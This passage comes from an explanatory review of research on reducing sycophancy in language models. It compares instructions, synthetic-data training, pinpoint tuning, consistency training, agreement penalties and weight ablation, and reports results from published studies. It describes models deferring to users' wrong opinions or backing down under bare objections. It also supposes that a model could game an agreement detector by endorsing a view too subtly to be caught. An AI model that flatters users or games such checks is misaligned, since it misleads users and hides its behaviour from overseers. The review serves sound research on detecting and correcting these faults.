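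The instructions also made the models follow experts less, which shouldn't have happened if they had suppressed only approval-seeking. Either following a user and following an expert rely on much the same process, or the instructions made the models reluctant to change any answer. The correlations don't show that the two drops were equally large, so an instruction may still reduce deference to users more than it reduces useful updating.

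### Early training remedies

Training could, in principle, be more precise than a warning, because the developer chooses what the examples teach. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. They turned labelled examples from public datasets into claims, for example that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. In each prompt, a user who claimed to be a linguistics professor agreed or disagreed with the claim, whether or not it was true. The model learned to give the true answer whatever the user's opinion.

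The researchers removed claims that the model got wrong when the prompt included no opinion. A model that doesn't know whether a claim is true can't learn that its truth is independent of the user's opinion, and may learn to answer at random instead.

Google's Flan-PaLM models repeated the user's opinion between 4.7% and 10.0% less often after training with this method, on questions with no right answer, such as political ones. The models were also tested on absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, endorsed by a user claiming to be a mathematics professor. The larger models agreed with the user before training but rejected nearly all the sums afterwards. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with all of them after training.

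In these training examples, a professor's opinion about linguistics carries no information. A model that learned this thoroughly would stop treating its users' opinions as evidence, even when they know more than it does. This drawback wouldn't show up on the addition problems, because the larger models already knew the answers. The benefit may also be narrow. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) reports that it appeared on survey questions about language-processing research but didn't extend to philosophy or politics.

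*Pinpoint tuning* trains only the parts of the network that seem responsible for the problem. In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for attention heads that made chat models apologise after the objection "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" They found that about 4% of the heads had a noticeable effect, and trained only those heads on conversations in which the assistant defends its right answers and corrects its wrong ones. The table shows results for Llama-2-13B.

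| Training | Right answers kept after an objection | Accuracy on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 33.9% |
| Whole network | 84.1% | 25.3% |
| 64 selected heads | 86.7% | 35.5% |

Training 64 random heads instead kept 74.1% of correct answers on average, so a large part of the benefit didn't depend on finding the right heads. The main advantage over training the whole network was that the model kept all of its mathematical ability.

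Since a bare objection contains no answer for the model to copy, pinpoint tuning must have acted on approval-seeking or on a learned habit of backing down. The improvement hardly carried over to questions where users first gave their own view. The model matched that view 83.5% of the time before the tuning and 81.3% after it.

Later work on Llama-3.1 by Chen and colleagues found that bare objections and stated opinions work through partly different attention heads, which may help explain why the training carried over only partly to opinion questions. But training the whole network carried over no better (80.7%), so the choice of heads can't be the only reason. The training conversations contained only objections, and the opinion questions had no right answers to defend.

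### The same answer with and without the cue

In *consistency training*, the developer asks the model a question without the user's opinion and saves the answer. The developer then adds an opinion to the question and trains the model to give the saved answer anyway. Nobody needs to know the right answer, so the method could also work for essays.

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-3.5 this way with one kind of cue, a user's suggestion that a randomly chosen option might be right. They tested it on that cue and eight others. For six of the nine, the table shows how much more often than chance, in percentage points, the cue led the model to a particular wrong answer. For the objection and the order of two texts, it shows how often the model changed its answer. The control model received further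 training on its own answers, without any cues.

| Cue | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's suggestion (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| An irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| The same question with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| An argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| The order of two texts being compared | 51 | 48 | 49 |

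The irrelevant fact is the most useful cue for telling the causes apart. For example, the prompt might mention that option B starts with L, the twelfth letter of the alphabet, and add that this may be irrelevant. Nobody has endorsed option B, so neither seeking approval nor weighing evidence should lead the model to choose it. The fall from 14 to 6 therefore suggests that training on a user's opinions also weakened something like copying.

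This is weaker evidence for a shared pathway because the results for "Are you sure?", which names no answer, also improved a lot. A more general change could explain both results, such as the model holding to its original answer more firmly or learning to ignore everything except the question. Transfer also depended on how varied the training was. When training used a single wording of the suggestion instead of many paraphrases, the average reduction on the other eight cues fell from 37% to 20%.

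*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares this method, which trains on outputs, with *activation consistency training*, which makes the model's internal states after the cue resemble those from the same prompt without it. The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally. Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong suggestion 67.8% of the time before training, 79.5% after training on outputs and 80.1% after training on internal states. Its accuracy on ordinary questions didn't fall.

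Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve. Training for consistent outputs raised its score from 86.0% to 89.2%, and training for consistent internal states raised it to 86.7%. Its accuracy without a suggestion fell slightly, from 90.3% to 89.1% and 87.8% respectively. The source of the example answers mattered much more. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers written by the older GPT-3.5, its accuracy fell to 66.4%. They also warn that consistency training might teach a model to ignore too much.

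### What consistency training leaves behind

That warning raises the question of whether a trained model still follows users who are right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested this on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They compared four versions of the training, each of which matches a different thing: the model's outputs, its internal states, its attention patterns, or how often it gives the suggested answer. The last version comes from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026).

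Before training, the models followed a suggestion more than half the time on questions they got wrong by themselves, whether it named the right answer or another wrong one. Training greatly reduced both rates, by nearly the same amount. The drop for right suggestions minus the drop for wrong ones was between −2 and +7 percentage points.

This is a real drawback if users are often right. But the test of judgment is slightly unfair, because the models couldn't answer the questions on their own and the prompt gave them no way to tell a reliable suggestion from an unreliable one. A prompt that stated how often the user had been right before would show whether the training had damaged the models' ability to weigh evidence or had only taught them to discount unsupported suggestions.

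The training examples would do little to teach a model to keep distinguishing right suggestions from wrong ones. About 80% of the suggestions in them were wrong, and even when a suggestion was right, the blind answer the model was learning to repeat was often wrong. When Gupta and colleagues changed the output-based method so that its target depended on whether the suggestion was right, the remedy mostly became weaker and no more selective.

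The position of the suggestion also mattered. Every training example put it before the question. When the researchers moved it to the end of the prompt, the methods based on internal states and attention patterns removed less than a tenth of the effect of wrong suggestions. So a model trained with "I gave this essay a 7" before the essay might still be swayed when that sentence comes after the essay. Rate matching on Llama depended much less on position.

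The researchers tested whether the training had removed the route from cue to answer by patching a small set of attention heads already known to carry such cues. After training, patching these heads corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors that cues caused, while patching random heads corrected at most 12%, so the old route was still in use. For the methods based on internal states and attention patterns, most of the improvement came from changes in earlier layers, which suggests that a weaker signal was reaching the cue-carrying heads.

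Output-based training barely changed how often Llama followed the five kinds of cue it hadn't seen in training. Chua and colleagues varied the wording and position of their suggestions and included worked reasoning, any of which may explain why transfer to other cues was stronger in GPT-3.5.

Consistency training also preserves whatever a model does when it sees no opinion. If a model rates every essay generously, training it to repeat its blind ratings won't make it stricter. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment by Africa and Mani in which this kind of training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic.

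### Penalising agreement

A developer can also lower the reward whenever a reply agrees with the user. This should mainly prevent approval-seeking, and the model could still keep a habit of copying that it learned from ordinary text.

The penalty that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derived only stops agreement with false beliefs from rising during preference optimization. Suppose the starting model chooses the manager's grade 5% of the time when the grade is hidden and 20% of the time when it is shown, and ordinary training would raise the 20% to 40%. Training with the penalty would keep it at 20%. The 15-point difference between the hidden and shown conditions, which came from copying or from trusting the manager, would remain.

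A larger penalty could push agreement below 20%, but it would also discourage justified agreement. The formula also applies only to false beliefs, and a score of 7 for an essay isn't clearly false. A model under strong optimization may learn to exploit the mistakes of the program that detects agreement, for example by endorsing the user's view too subtly for the program to detect.

Papadatos and Freedman tested a penalty of this type on praise. They trained a probe to detect sycophancy from a reward model's internal state and subtracted the probe's score from the reward. OpenChat-3.5 then wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, and the program kept the comment with the highest reward. Some prompts said the user really liked the poem, and others that the user really disliked it. The researchers measured sycophancy as:

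positivity gap = how often "like" made the comment more positive − how often "dislike" did

A model that is equally warm to everyone scores zero. As the program chose from more comments, the gap grew with the original reward but shrank with the penalty. However, the program only chose among comments from an unchanged model, so the test doesn't show what the model would learn from the penalty. Nor does it show whether a mark out of ten would move less, because it measured tone.

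The effects of such corrections on reward models aren't always predictable. Fein and colleagues removed the internal direction that separates agreeing with a user's suggested answer from disagreeing with it. The Allen Institute's reward model then favoured wrong suggestions less often on exam questions (36.2%, down from 50.0%) but more often on mathematics problems (88.7%, up from 75.6%).

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) splits the reward into two parts, so that a model can't earn all of it by never changing its answer. One part requires the answer to stay the same when somebody with authority asserts something, and the other requires it to change when the evidence in the prompt changes. But these requirements count an authority's word only as pressure, so a model that met both perfectly would respond to a new document and ignore an examiner with an excellent record. The second part also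 requires only that the answer change, not that it change by the right amount.

### Changing the network or its probabilities

Interventions inside the network can reduce agreement without retraining. Ablating opinion heads reduced it with little loss of accuracy on plain questions, while weakening the sense of an addressee mostly reduced validation. Papadatos and Freedman describe less consistent results from earlier steering experiments on Llama 2. Subtracting a "sycophancy" direction reduced sycophancy as expected, but adding the direction sometimes reduced sycophancy too.

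Shapira and colleagues found and zeroed a tiny set of weights that supported deference to the user. Sycophancy fell significantly, and scores on standard tests of ability barely changed. But the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources, a change that a developer who checked only the standard tests would have missed.

A program can instead adjust the model's probabilities as it picks an answer. In the two-grade example, the log-odds in favour of the 5 were 2.2 without the manager's opinion and −1.1 with it. The program could run both prompts and choose a point in between:

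mixed log-odds = 2.2 − share × 3.3

A share of 0 ignores the manager, and a share of 1 gives the model's usual answer. If the manager picks the better grade 80% of the time, Bayes' rule says the log-odds should shift by log(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.4. The right share is then about 0.42, which gives the 5 a probability of 69%. This method shrinks the effects of all three causes together, so it can correct the size of the shift even when the cause is unknown.

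The program could reach the same 69% by applying Bayes' rule to the blind rating, without a second run. The second run would be worth doing mainly when the manager gives reasons that only the model can read.

### Remedies and causes compared

In this table, "tested" means an experiment used a prompt that nearly isolates the cause. "Inferred" means the effect follows from how the remedy works or from less direct evidence.

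| Remedy | Copying | Approval-seeking | Evidence-weighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the prior choice | Removed (inferred) | Removed (inferred) | Removed, even where useful (inferred) |
| Judging blind, then using a formula | Removed (inferred) | Removed (inferred) | Set by the user's record (inferred) |
| Hiding which opinion is the user's | Unchanged (inferred) | Reduced (inferred) | Can't use the user's record (inferred) |
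| Instructions against sycophancy | Unknown | Unknown | Reduced (tested) |
| Synthetic data | Unknown | Unknown | Reduced (inferred) |
| Pinpoint tuning on objections | Unknown | Reduced (inferred) | Unknown |
| Consistency training | Reduced in GPT-3.5 (tested) | Reduced (inferred) | Reduced (inferred) |
| Penalty on agreement | Starting level remains (inferred) | Reduced (inferred) | Unknown |
| Removing weights | Unknown | Unknown | Reduced (tested) |

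The approval-seeking column contains no tested effects. Researchers could test each remedy by running the prompt in which the manager gave a careful 7 but would welcome a lower rating, both before and after applying the remedy.

### When a remedy only makes the model firmer

Most of these studies counted changed answers, so a remedy can look successful just because it makes the model stick more firmly to its first answer, as post-training does. Suppose a remedy doubles the model's lead for the 5 from 2.2 to 4.4 and leaves the manager's push at 3.3. The model, which used to switch to the 7, now gives the 5 a probability of 75%. It would also stay with the 5 if the 7 came from an examiner whose record justified a push of 3.3.

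A model can also seem resistant to suggestions because it favours one answer letter. After rate matching, Gemma answered D on 54% of questions that contained no cue, and a model that usually answers D will rarely follow a suggestion of A, B or C. Gupta and colleagues therefore used a stricter count that treated every wrong answer as following the cue and excluded questions whose right answer was the letter the model chose most often. By that measure, the training removed only 18% of the effect of suggestions placed just after the options, and 10% of the effect of those placed at the end of the prompt.

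A developer could separate these outcomes by measuring, before and after the remedy, how far each of three prompts shifts the model's log-odds toward an answer. One prompt mentions the answer without attributing it to anyone, another attributes it to the user, and the third attributes it to someone else with the same stated record as the user. A remedy for copying should reduce all three shifts. A remedy for approval-seeking should reduce only the extra shift that appears when the answer is attributed to the user rather than the other person. If the shifts stay the same but fewer answers change, the model has only become more confident in its original answers. A single rate of agreement can't distinguish between these outcomes.
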